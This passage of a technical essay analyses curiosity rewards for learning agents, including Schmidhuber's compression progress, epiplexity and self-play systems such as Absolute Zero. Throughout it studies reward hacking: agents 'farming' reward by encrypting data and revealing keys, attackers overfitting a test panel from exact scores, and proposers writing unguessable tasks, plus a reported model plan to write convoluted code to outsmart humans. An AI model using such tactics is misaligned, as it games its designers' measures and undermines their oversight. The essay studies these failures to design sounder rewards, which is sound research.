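[E(0) − E(1)] + [E(1) − E(2)] + … + [E(T−1) − E(T)] = E(0) − E(T).

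The middle terms cancel, as they did in the lifetime formula for Schmidhuber's reward. If the loss goes from 3.0 to 2.4, back up to 2.6 and then down to 1.9, the rewards are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.7. Their sum, 1.1, is how much the model has improved.

The lifetime formula also has a term for the bits needed to encode new data when they arrive, and farming increases this term without limit. The audit has no new data, so the term disappears. A key to one encrypted stream doesn't help the model predict anything in the audit, so revealing it earns nothing. Nobody has to decide whether the stream looked random or whether the agent made it. Self-made data can still earn reward if the agent learns something from them that the audit covers, as it might from practice exercises.

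The proof fails if the agent is scored on its own stream. Write E(P, t) for the loss on data P after update t, and suppose the agent trains on data P₁ and then on data P₂. The two rewards add up to

E(P₁, 0) − E(P₁, 1) + E(P₂, 1) − E(P₂, 2).

The middle terms no longer cancel, because they measure the same model on different data. This leaves E(P₂, 1) − E(P₁, 1), the jump in loss when the agent switches to data it predicts less well. The agent chooses the data, so it can cause that jump any number of times, as the farming device does with every new stream.

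Mittal and Gupta measured progress of between 29 and 30 on the learner's own stream, in units of about 1.44 bits, but only between 0.72 and 0.74 on the audit. The gap was roughly fortyfold both with no added bias in the choice of data and with a moderate bias, so the two scores diverged even without steering the learner towards misleading data. With the strongest bias, the audit score became slightly negative.

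### How many test questions it takes

Nobody can test a model on an entire distribution, so the reward has to come from a finite panel of n examples. Suppose that for every model the agent could reach, the panel's loss differs from the true loss by at most Δ. Rewards measured on the panel also cancel in the middle, which leaves the panel's loss at the start minus its loss at the end. The first can be too high by Δ and the second too low by Δ, so the total reward is at most

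E(0) − E(T) + 2Δ.

The allowance of 2Δ doesn't grow with the number of updates. If there are N possible models and no loss exceeds R, then with probability 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

With a million models, a maximum loss of 4.6 (the cap in the experiments) and 95 per cent confidence, 2Δ is about 1.2 for a panel of 500 examples and 0.12 for 50,000. For the smaller panel, 2Δ is larger than the entire audit progress of 0.72 to 0.74. In practice, errors are often smaller than the formula allows, but Mittal and Gupta found that they shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the theoretical n^−0.5.

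A large neural network can represent far more than a million models, including some that have memorised the panel. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 examples, it appeared to gain 2.39, but its loss on fresh examples rose by 1.50.

Hiding the examples isn't enough if the agent sees its exact score after every attempt. In another test, an attacker that saw only the scores made 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 examples. In all 20 runs it pushed the apparent progress past the allowance of 1.64, with an average excess of 3.24. Rounding the scores reduced the excess to zero, and scoring each attempt on a fresh subsample kept it at 1.37. The attack also failed on panels of 3,200 examples or more. An agent that can no longer earn reward from data it makes itself has a strong incentive to try this attack.

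### Grid puzzles and noise

The main experiment tested whether the audit reward leads a learner to useful training data. Mittal and Gupta used 24 families of learnable grid puzzles, in which the learner has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another, and eight families of pure noise. A scheduler chose which family to train on next, favouring those that had brought the most reward. They changed only the reward between versions and ran each version with 20 random seeds.

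| How the learner chose its data | Accuracy on active grid cells | Share of samples spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable families only (for comparison) | 0.391 | 0% |
| Audit reward | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Error in predicting features the agent can affect | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

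Prediction error did badly, as expected from the "Noisy TV" problem. The audit reward's advantage over uniform sampling was much smaller than its advantage over prediction error. Uniform sampling draws a quarter of its samples from noise, because eight of the 32 families are noise, and the audit reward lowered that share by only about three percentage points. It raised accuracy by 0.011 over uniform sampling, which is most of the available gain, since even a learner that never sampled noise gained only 0.015. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead in accuracy is narrow and put more weight on how little the learner sampled noise. But a learner trained with one of the other rewards sampled noise even less and ended up with much lower accuracy.

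More importantly for farming, none of the eight noise families had a key. An agent rewarded for ordinary compression progress also loses interest in pure noise, so a reward vulnerable to farming could have passed this test. A direct test would add a family of grids made by a pseudorandom generator, using a fresh seed each time and showing it to the learner afterwards. The proof implies that learning those seeds would bring no lasting reward, provided the panel is large enough and stays sealed. Whether a real scheduler would then leave that family alone still has to be tested.

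The closest approach to an audit reward for self-made data comes from systems in which one model invents problems and another solves them. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a copy of the solver on a group of invented problems, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the whole group with the gain in accuracy, so every reward requires an extra training run. *CompassPlay* avoids this by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on a problem would change the solver. An invented problem earns more if its gradient is closer to that of the reference problems. In the coding version, the reference is a fixed outside set of problems with known solutions, which is left out of the problem-maker's prompts.

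### The price of a fixed test

A sealed audit stops farming by making the total reward finite. The loss cannot fall below the level set by the audit's randomness, so an agent earns no more curiosity reward once it predicts the audit as well as possible. It also earns nothing for discoveries that don't improve those predictions. If all the test examples concern falling objects, discovering magnetism earns a reward only if it helps the agent predict how objects fall.

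If the designer later adds examples about magnetism, the average loss will probably jump, and the agent can earn reward by bringing it down again. A farming agent exploits the same jump, but here the designer causes it. This is safe as long as the agent has no influence over what goes into the audit. That becomes difficult to ensure when the agent knows more than its designers, because they will want to ask it which new subjects are worth testing.

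### Asking a language model what is interesting

A designer could let a judge assess new data as they appear and decide which count, instead of listing subjects. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for this, on the theory that it has learned what people find interesting from the text they write. The method works much like Looks's weights. The model is given a list of the tasks an agent already does well and marks other tasks as interesting or boring, and the system multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001.

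They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were too hard. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting two, three or up to ten pieces of wood. These tasks are closer to farming than Mittal and Gupta's noise is, because an agent can make real progress on them without learning much of value. An agent that chose tasks at random learned three of the interesting ones, and an agent that chose only by its learning progress learned nine. When it used the language model's filter as well, it learned 14. The filter also helped when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or rewordings of them ("gather wood" for "collect wood").

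A filter like this would probably reject "decrypt stream 18 with a new key" after 17 similar tasks. But in these experiments nobody tried to get uninteresting tasks past it. Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to pass the filter would eventually find tasks that the filter wrongly classifies as interesting, and they suggest correcting the filter with further human feedback.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to invent the tasks as well, by writing simulated worlds in code. A second check compares each new task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it seems dull. The system produced a wider variety of tasks than a version without these judgments of interest. It also scored higher on a measure of continuing progress, but this is weaker evidence because the measure also relies on a language model to judge whether each task is interesting.

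Language models also don't judge interest quite as people do. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked people and 12 language models to rate mathematics problems. For problems written by people, the models' average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. For problems written by language models, even the best model's ratings accounted for only about 11 per cent (a correlation of 0.336). The samples were small, but a filter for self-made data would have to judge problems written by models. Reasoning models, unlike people, also gave nearly the same ratings for interest as for difficulty. A farming agent can make its puzzles as difficult as it likes by adding random bits to the key, so it could easily get high ratings from a judge that mistakes difficulty for interest.

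Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to using human taste at all. What helps a person learn may not help a machine that knows different things and learns differently, and a language model has no special way of knowing what it could learn next. They also doubt that the model can tell promising directions from dead ends in fields that people haven't explored, which would also be hard for the rover at the edge of its first crater.

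One answer is to ask the language model a narrower question. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a problem-maker and a solver on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. A third model, the Guide, scored each invented problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver hadn't yet proved. Without the Guide, the problem-maker drifted towards long, convoluted statements, and more than 80 per cent of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". With the Guide, that share stayed close to its level in the original theorems.

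The Guide's scores stayed high during long training, and the problems remained useful even though the problem-maker was learning to raise those scores. That is some evidence that a language model can withstand the pressure Zhang and colleagues worry about. But Bailey and colleagues had first done a long trial run, in which they read the invented problems for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws, so people were still setting the weights. The fixed set of theorems also limits the system in the same way as a fixed audit. The system invents problems only for unproved theorems, so it would stop once the solver had proved all 3,323.

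## Separating learnable structure from pseudorandom bits

A system that stops after 3,323 theorems is more limited than a mathematician, who can always make up another problem. Schmidhuber wanted his theory to cover people who make up their own material. He defines curiosity as the desire to create or discover data with regularities that are still unknown, and he names pure mathematicians, composers and dancers among those who feel it. Banning self-made data would therefore defeat part of the reward's purpose.

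Some of his examples come from his own life, and in them he learned from data he had made himself. He drew a woman's face whose features follow a simple geometric grid, and a butterfly with a vase of flowers, made entirely of circular arcs. Finding the regularities that made these drawings possible took hundreds of failed attempts, and he found it extremely rewarding. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he saw in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

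Distinguishing these activities from decrypting the thousandth stream is harder. Schmidhuber wants the new data to be "non-random, non-arbitrary", and a key made of coin flips is arbitrary, but his reward formula has no term for arbitrariness. He also writes that artists often combine familiar things so that the whole has a shorter description than the parts have separately. An encrypted stream and its key also have a shorter description together than separately, by almost 8 billion bits.

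A more promising difference is what the learner has afterwards. A juggler has a skill with many parts that work together in every later throw, and a mathematician has a theorem to use in later proofs, but after the thousandth stream the agent has only one more 128-bit number. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much a bounded learner can learn from data.

### Two parts of a description

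A description of data can consist of a model and the details that the model leaves open. For falling objects, the model is the law and the details are the measurement errors. Finzi and colleagues set a time limit T and consider every program that can do two things within it: calculate the probability of any data it is given, and generate samples with those probabilities. They then pick the program P that minimises

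length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(data)),

where the average covers everything the source of the data might produce. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the source. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that remain unpredictable to an observer with that time limit. If two programs tie, the shorter one counts.

For a million fair coin flips, the best program gives every string the same probability. That program is very short, so the epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. For alternating bits, both are tiny. A source has high epiplexity only if a long program predicts it better than any short one, and the better predictions save more bits than the extra program length adds.

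An older measure called sophistication also separates structure from noise, but for observers with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit makes it fail. A small program that runs any other program and stops it at the time limit could serve as the "model" of every string, with everything specific to the string in the second part of the description. Their own definition avoids this by requiring a model to calculate probabilities as well, which the small program could do only by checking all the programs that might print the string.

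For a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random k-bit key to n bits, they prove that

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the best advantage that any efficient test has over guessing. In a secure generator ε is negligible, so the output counts almost entirely as randomness and contains almost no structure. Kolmogorov complexity puts this output with the simple strings, and epiplexity puts it with coin flips.

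The proof depends on averaging over all keys. For any single stream, a program with the right key written into it is both short and fast, and the definition ignores how hard that program is to find. Under the definition, that stream would therefore have about 5,128 bits of structure and no randomness, even before anyone had revealed the key. (The logarithmic penalty for running time failed for a similar reason.) A reward for structure would have to be based on the model the agent has actually found.

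### Reading structure off a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information ends up in them. Their simpler method compares the network at each step of training with the finished one:

estimated structure = sum over all steps of (bits needed by the network at that step − bits needed by the final network).

Both numbers refer to the piece of data the network is about to learn from. On a graph of the training loss, the sum is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 1 bit per symbol over a million symbols, the region is a triangle with an area of a million bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

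They concede that this method isn't rigorous. A stricter method, which typically takes two to ten times as long, trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions at each step. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times higher, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. For equal amounts of data, web text had the most structure, followed by records of chess games and then small photographs. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was random by this measure, since no network could predict the exact pixels.

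### Structure from an eight-bit rule

The clearest demonstration uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict how a starting row of 64 cells would look 48 steps later. They measured structure and randomness for 100 million output symbols, using networks with one to nine layers and widths from 16 to 512.

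| Rule | What the automaton produces | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the starting row, shifted along | low | low | quickly reaches its minimum |
| 30 | apparent noise | maximal | almost none | hardly falls |
| 54 | patterns that travel and collide | medium | high | keeps falling slowly |

Rule 15 is easy because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel and the row has only shifted. Rule 54 takes just as many bits to write down, yet the networks could learn a lot from it.

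In classical information theory, processing data with a fixed program can't increase its Shannon entropy, and can raise its Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the program. But Finzi and colleagues prove that processing can add information for an observer with limited computation. A pseudorandom generator that expands a k-bit key into n bits raises the key's time-bounded entropy by at least n − k − nε − c bits. When nε and c are small, expanding a 256-bit key into a million bits creates almost a million bits of randomness for that observer.

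The theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows that, if one-way functions exist, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very slow rate. The case that computation creates large amounts of structure therefore rests on experiments and examples. One example is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, but its network has tens of millions of parameters. A player with unlimited time would need only the rules and an exhaustive search, but a player with limited computation has to know about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

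Games and ciphers both start from short programs, but a bounded learner has much to learn from a game and little to learn from a cipher stream beyond the cipher itself.

The results for automata also depend heavily on the learner. An ordinary program can apply Rule 30 for 48 steps with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates and get every cell right. "Maximal" entropy therefore describes what these networks could learn from these examples, and a compressor that can write small programs might find no randomness. Finzi and colleagues also let some networks write out intermediate rows of Rule 54 before giving the last one. With little computing power, these networks did worse than those that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount of computing power, they suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule and were applying it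 repeatedly.

### What a revealed key adds to the model

Finzi and colleagues don't calculate the effect of revealing a key, but the calculation is simple for the gigabyte streams. It uses the agent's current compressor as the model. The table shows the second cycle, when the agent already knows the cipher and the first key.

| Moment | Model | Data, given the model | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
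| The second key has arrived | 5,128 | 8,000,000,128 | 8,000,005,256 |
| The agent has learned from it | 5,256 | almost 0 | 5,256 |

The total shrinks by 8 billion bits while the model grows by 128 bits. A designer could reward the agent for growing the model instead of shrinking the total. A thousand cycles would then earn only 133,000 bits, the same as an ideal reasoner would earn from information gain.

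The agent would switch to shorter streams, though, because length no longer affects its reward and it has no reason to spend 22 hours watching a gigabyte. A stream of 256 bits followed by a 128-bit key also makes the model grow by 128 bits, because storing the key saves more bits than the key takes up. At 100,000 bits per second, the agent could earn about 33,000 bits of reward every second from such streams. Learning a law of physics with a 500-bit description would earn it as much as 15 milliseconds of watching them.

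The formal definition can prevent this, because it lets a model assign a probability to the whole history at once. Such a model can contain the rule that each stream comes from the key that follows it, and leave the keys in the second part of the description. The total length is the same as before, and the definition breaks ties in favor of the shorter program. Each new key then adds 128 bits of randomness and no structure, so the agent earns reward only for learning the cipher. To apply this definition, the designer needs a compressor that can use later data to explain earlier data.

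The same distinction applies to puzzles whose keys the agent has to guess. Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. After training, the network's total loss on the final row was about one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network tried every combination. Epiplexity also rose, because the network had to learn to infer the hidden cells, which the program generating the data doesn't do. An agent rewarded for finding structure would earn reward for learning to solve this kind of puzzle, but the hidden bits of the next puzzle would count as random.

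A designer who relied on the training curve would lose all of this protection. The area under the curve is the total code length of the data on arrival minus its code length under the final model, which is nearly the formula for lifetime compression progress. The first gigabyte and its key would take 8,000,000,128 bits to encode on arrival and almost none later, so the estimate would be 8 billion bits of structure for a model of 5,128 bits. The method depends on the data coming from an unchanging source, and a farming agent can violate that assumption at any time. The stricter method gives an upper limit on the model's length, but that limit can also be far too high. Finzi and colleagues did not test either method on data made to raise the score.

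### An endless supply of structure

Even with a perfect measure of structure, the agent could still earn plenty of reward from data it makes itself. If each cell in a cellular automaton responded to two neighbours on each side instead of one, there would be 32 combinations of cell states and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. The agent could study the rules that produce travelling patterns, or invent chess variants with arbitrary pieces and learn to play each one well. The rules of each variant would take up only a few hundred bytes, but learning to play it might earn megabytes of reward.

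Whether this counts as farming depends on what the designer wanted. The agent acquires a large body of knowledge about each game, unlike when it learns a key, but that knowledge may be useless outside the game. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model contains, regardless of what the structure is about, and that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

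They have some evidence that it can help, though only from two chess tasks. They trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. In the second format, the network has to infer how the position could have arisen. This made the data harder to predict and increased both entropy and epiplexity. After further training on the two tasks, the networks trained on positions first were no better at chess puzzles but significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

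In an earlier and broader experiment on language models, a scheduler favoured whichever parts of a text collection were currently reducing the loss fastest. Finzi and colleagues calculate that the text it chose contained more structure than ordinarily sampled text, and the model trained on it also did better on other tasks. They cite other work in which training on complex automata helped with later tasks more than training on simple or chaotic ones, so computer-generated structure can be worth learning. None of these experiments let the learner generate new data to earn reward for structure.

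A reward for the size of the model would also undervalue short laws. Schmidhuber's favourite discoveries explain a great deal with very little code, but this reward doesn't measure how much they explain, and finding them could even reduce it. In the Rule 54 experiment, epiplexity fell when the networks apparently replaced many rules of thumb with the exact rule. An agent rewarded for added structure would lose reward at that moment, so it would earn more by avoiding the discovery and continuing to collect rules of thumb.

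### The chance of another breakthrough

Compression progress and epiplexity both score data after the agent has learned from it, but an agent that makes its own data has to decide beforehand what is worth the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define the interestingness of something as the compression progress an agent can expect from further work on it. They ask whether the agent can predict this from its past progress.

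Their forecast uses the curve of description length against running time, in which each drop is a breakthrough. Suppose the agent has followed the curve up to some point and the last drop was a distance s before it. They call s the stagnation length and show that, typically,

probability of another drop = 2^(−s + O(log n)),

where n is the length of the data and O(log n) stands for a correction of at most a constant times log n. Apart from the correction, each extra unit of stagnation halves the chance. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. This differs from many practical methods, which look mainly at how large the latest progress was.

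The quantity s is measured in bits of model complexity, not in seconds or computing steps. Converting it to running time requires the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable one, so most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible. For a gigabyte, log₂ n is about 33, so the correction makes the formula of little use until the stagnation length is well above that.

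The forecast also depends on the prior, meaning which data the agent expects the world to contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors:

- The length prior treats data as if a monkey had typed them at random. If another breakthrough comes, it saves only about 2 bits.
- The algorithmic prior treats data as the output of a program the monkey typed. Let g be the distance from the point the agent has reached on the complexity scale to the length of its current description. Another breakthrough is then about g − 1 times as likely as under the length prior and saves about g/2 bits. For g = 100, expected progress is 2,475 times as large.
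- The speed prior also penalises long running times, so it gives almost no chance of another breakthrough. If a shorter description existed, the agent would probably have found it already.

They tested these predictions by running every small program in three systems. A 2-tag system repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string, deletes the first two symbols and appends a string that depends on the symbol it read. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, and they used seven of them.

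| System | Programs included | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag | rules with a combined length of up to 13 | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | starting patterns of up to 25 bits, on 512 cells | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | up to 11 instructions | about 2.3 billion |

Each program ran for up to 100,000 steps. Whenever several programs produced the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber recorded how much shorter the shortest program became as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less progress remained on average. Expected remaining progress was highest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, it was higher than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

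This supports the forecast for ordinary small programs. It can't test the forecast on encryption, because 11 Brainfuck instructions hold only about 31 bits, too few for a 128-bit key.

### When the controller knows that the key is coming

An agent that looked only at its own progress on a single encrypted stream would soon give up, because the description stays at 8 billion bits however long the agent works on it. The longer the agent goes without progress, the worse its forecast gets. But if the agent judges the device as a whole, it sees a breakthrough roughly every 22 hours, a rate of recent progress that few sciences could match.

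Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect an experienced agent to consider content as well as the curve, learning, for instance, that noisy data soon stop yielding progress while mathematical proofs keep yielding it. After a few cycles with the device, it would correctly forecast 8 billion bits of progress from the next stream, as a good forecaster in Schmidhuber's 1991 system would. Since their criterion predicts compression progress, a controller that predicts the key's arrival should rate the stream as extremely interesting.

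A designer could count only the progress that the agent can make by thinking about data it already has. The agent would then reject the stream, because finding a 128-bit key is hopeless, but it would still accept a puzzle with a 40-bit key. It would also welcome the 128-bit key as soon as it appeared, because those 128 bits would shorten its history by 8 billion bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call new data interesting in context when they allow shorter descriptions of the agent's history, and few observations could do this better than the key.

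Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warn in *Position* that self-made data may be shallow, bringing some early progress and then nothing more. They recommend building environments where each discovery leads to further ones at many scales, as seems to happen in biology and weather, and in artificial systems such as the Mandelbrot set or the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. They don't discuss encrypted streams, but a single encrypted stream fails this test because it allows one breakthrough and no further progress.

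But a farming agent could imitate such depth. It could divide a gigabyte into ten parts and encrypt them with keys of 20, 24, 28, and up to 56 random bits, so that each part takes 16 times as long to crack as the one before. At 100 million trials per second, the first breakthrough would take 5 thousandths of a second and the last about 11 years, and each would save 800 million bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that nobody has yet formally defined a prior that favours data with real depth. A long series of drops in the curve isn't enough to show real depth, because the agent learns only one method and 380 random bits from all ten.

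## What happens in systems that invent their own problems

Researchers have been building programs that invent their own problems since the 1990s. The recent ones are language models that earn reward when a problem turns out to be hard but solvable. This reward differs from compression progress and stops the cipher device, but an agent can still farm it in another way that doesn't require revealing a key.

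### Betting against a partner that can refuse

In 1997 Schmidhuber replaced the single curious controller with two competing modules. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) explains that he did this because his 1990 agent always had to predict every detail of its future input, such as each pixel. The new design can ask any yes/no question that a computer can settle, such as whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 after a certain program has run up to a special interrupt instruction. The modules bet on the answer, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

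The two modules compose each program jointly, and either can veto an experiment from which it predicts no gain. A bet therefore takes place only if both make confident but conflicting predictions. The loser then learns from the result, in the simplest version by becoming a copy of the winner, so repeating the experiment earns no further reward. In one of Schmidhuber's simulations, this search for surprises sped up the collection of external reward. Schmidhuber noted in a later overview that the games also took into account how much computation learning required.

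A module could profit repeatedly from a secret key if the other module kept accepting its bets. Suppose module A draws a random 128-bit key and puts it in a storage cell that module B hasn't read. The key can't stay in A's private memory, because the system has to run the program to settle the bet. A then proposes a program that reads the key, runs a cipher and outputs one bit. A has already computed the bit, but B can only guess. B is wrong half the time, and then the modules disagree and A wins. A therefore earns 1/2 per question on average, and B loses the same amount. A gigabyte of cipher output supplies 8 billion questions, so A would collect about 4 billion if B accepted them all.

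B can stop this without breaking the cipher. It can learn that it loses every dispute of this kind, which should take a handful of bets, and then use its veto.

A could try mixing rigged questions with honest ones that look the same to B. Say B wins 60 per cent of the honest disputes, for an average gain of 0.2 each. If a share q of all disputes is rigged, B's average gain is

0.2 × (1 − q) − q,

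which stays positive as long as q is below 1/6. B then has good reason to keep playing, even though A is cheating in up to a sixth of the disputes. But A's average is the same number with the opposite sign, so A loses whenever B gains. A profits only while B misjudges the bets.

The two modules also can't work together to earn endless reward, since their rewards always add up to zero. Compression progress lacks this protection, because no other module loses reward when the agent earns 8 billion bits from a revealed key.

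But the veto can also prevent useful bets. Two modules that refuse every bet also earn zero each, and the scoring gives them no reason to prefer an active game. B also has reason to refuse bets about real knowledge, since it will lose them if, for example, A has discovered the law of falling objects and B hasn't. Copying the winner onto the loser passes the law on, but only if B accepts a bet first.

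### Looking for the cheapest unsolved problem

Schmidhuber's next design, *POWERPLAY* (2011), has no opponent. It searches through pairs, each with a new task and a change to the current problem solver. It accepts a pair if the changed solver provably solves the new task and every earlier one, while the unchanged solver fails on the new task. Typical versions first try the pairs that need the least computing time and memory, given what the system has already stored, so the next problem is the simplest one the solver can't yet handle.

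Several of these rules work against farming. The solver can't gain by forgetting and relearning, because it must keep solving all its old tasks. A gigabyte stream counts as only one task, so long streams bring no advantage. A random 128-bit key would also take very long to find, because Levin's kind of program search would try about 2¹²⁸ other changes before reaching one that contained it.

However, short arbitrary answers take few bits to describe. Suppose each task on a numbered list has an arbitrary 20-bit answer that is easy to check but that the solver can't work out in the time allowed. Describing a task and its answer then takes about 20 bits plus the bits for the task's number. If a useful skill and its task take 40 bits together, each of the first million or so tasks on the list takes no more than that with its answer, because its number is 20 bits or fewer. The framework could store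 about a million useless answers before it reached the skill, and each time it would have to confirm that the old answers still worked.

The rule for novelty makes this worse. *POWERPLAY* observes that ordinary solvers tend to generalise to many tasks they weren't trained on, and that the search keeps looking for tasks where this generalisation fails. It always fails on tasks with arbitrary answers. Whether a particular implementation would fill up with such tasks depends on which tasks its designers allow it to express.

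### Absolute Zero

Today's systems mostly use copies of one language model in two roles, a proposer that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained such a pair on programming puzzles without giving it any puzzles written by people. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s lies between 0 and 1, and zero if s is exactly 0 or 1.

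The paper estimates the solver's success rate, s, from eight attempts, so the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right only once, even though the paper describes this reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

Each task comes from a short Python program. The solver must predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The system runs the program to get the correct answer, so it doesn't rely on the proposer for it.

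A proposed program must run without errors and return something, avoid a list of forbidden modules, and produce the same output in two separate runs. The forbidden modules include *random*, *time* and *datetime*, as well as *hashlib* and *bcrypt*, which scramble data in a way that is infeasible to reverse. Zhao and colleagues present the list as a safety measure for the computer that runs the code, and they exclude random programs because the answers are hard to verify. They don't mention farming, but the ban on hashing also removes the easiest way to make puzzles that nobody can solve backwards.

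The training raised the combined score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 40.2 to 50.4 on nine outside benchmarks, three in coding and six in mathematics. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training consisted entirely of programming puzzles. The final combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that uses human problems.

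Little of this gain was due to the proposer's reward. In one test, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both. Most of the gain would have come without rewarding the proposer, and we can't tell from the benchmark scores whether that reward encourages good tasks.

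The proposed programs grew more complex and more varied during training. Zhao and colleagues also compared the proposer's programs with the solver's reconstructions of the same functions. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 points higher on average on a scale of how hard code is to follow. The researchers remark that the proposer often made code look more convoluted, but the difference is small, since one extra loop or condition adds at least a full point on such scales.

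At step 132, the Llama model's written reasoning included a plan to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function to outsmart both machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues report this as a safety warning. It is weaker as evidence of drift, because they had instructed the model to write programs whose results are difficult to predict and had described the task as an IQ test.

The model took a more obvious shortcut in a variant that the researchers abandoned. To make tasks harder over time, they required some new programs to call older ones. The model often wrote a program that just returned the older program's result, which met the requirement without making the task harder. The researchers suggested checking for this automatically but left that to future work.

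### A task that never gets easier

The three checks still allow farming. Suppose the proposer writes a program that multiplies and adds whole numbers 100,000 times, keeping only the last few digits each time, and then returns a number from 0 to 3. The program passes the checks because it runs in Python in a fraction of a second, gives the same answer every time, and uses no forbidden module. The solver can't run code, and its answers are limited to about 8,000 tokens, so it can't work through all the steps. If the arithmetic mixes the digits well enough that no shortcut exists, the solver has to guess, and it will be right a quarter of the time.

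If each guess is right with probability p, the proposer's expected reward from eight attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The second term is the chance that all eight guesses fail, in which case the proposer gets nothing. The table also gives p × (1 − p), the variance of a single answer, which another self-play system uses to reward its proposer.

| Hidden bits in the answer | Chance of guessing right | Expected reward in Absolute Zero | Variance |
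|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

No success rate has an expected reward above 0.65, so guessing tasks with two hidden bits, which the solver gets right a quarter of the time, are about ideal for the proposer. A learnable task with the same success rate earns exactly as much. But learnable tasks get easier and earn less as the solver learns, so the proposer has to find new ones. The success rate on guessing tasks stays at one in four however long training lasts. A proposer that maximised its reward over a long enough run would therefore have an incentive to move towards guessing tasks.

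Zhao and colleagues do not report this. The tasks they describe involve manipulating strings, finding runs of numbers with a given sum, or calculating the area of a triangle. The model had learned to write code from human examples, so it probably started out far more likely to propose such exercises than an arithmetic scrambler. Their main runs lasted 500 training steps, which may not have been enough to change that.

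Later systems use similar safeguards. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long sequences of actions, also scores each task on eight attempts by the solver. The system gives the proposer no reward for malformed tasks or tasks whose completion it can't verify, and it doesn't train the solver on them. The scrambler would pass such a check because its answer is easy to verify, even though it teaches nothing.

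### Adding outside documents

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise used no existing tasks or human answers. A Challenger earns reward for posing problems at the edge of a Solver's ability, and the two improve in turn. *R-Zero* raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained 3.81 points on general reasoning and OctoThinker-3B had gained 3.65.

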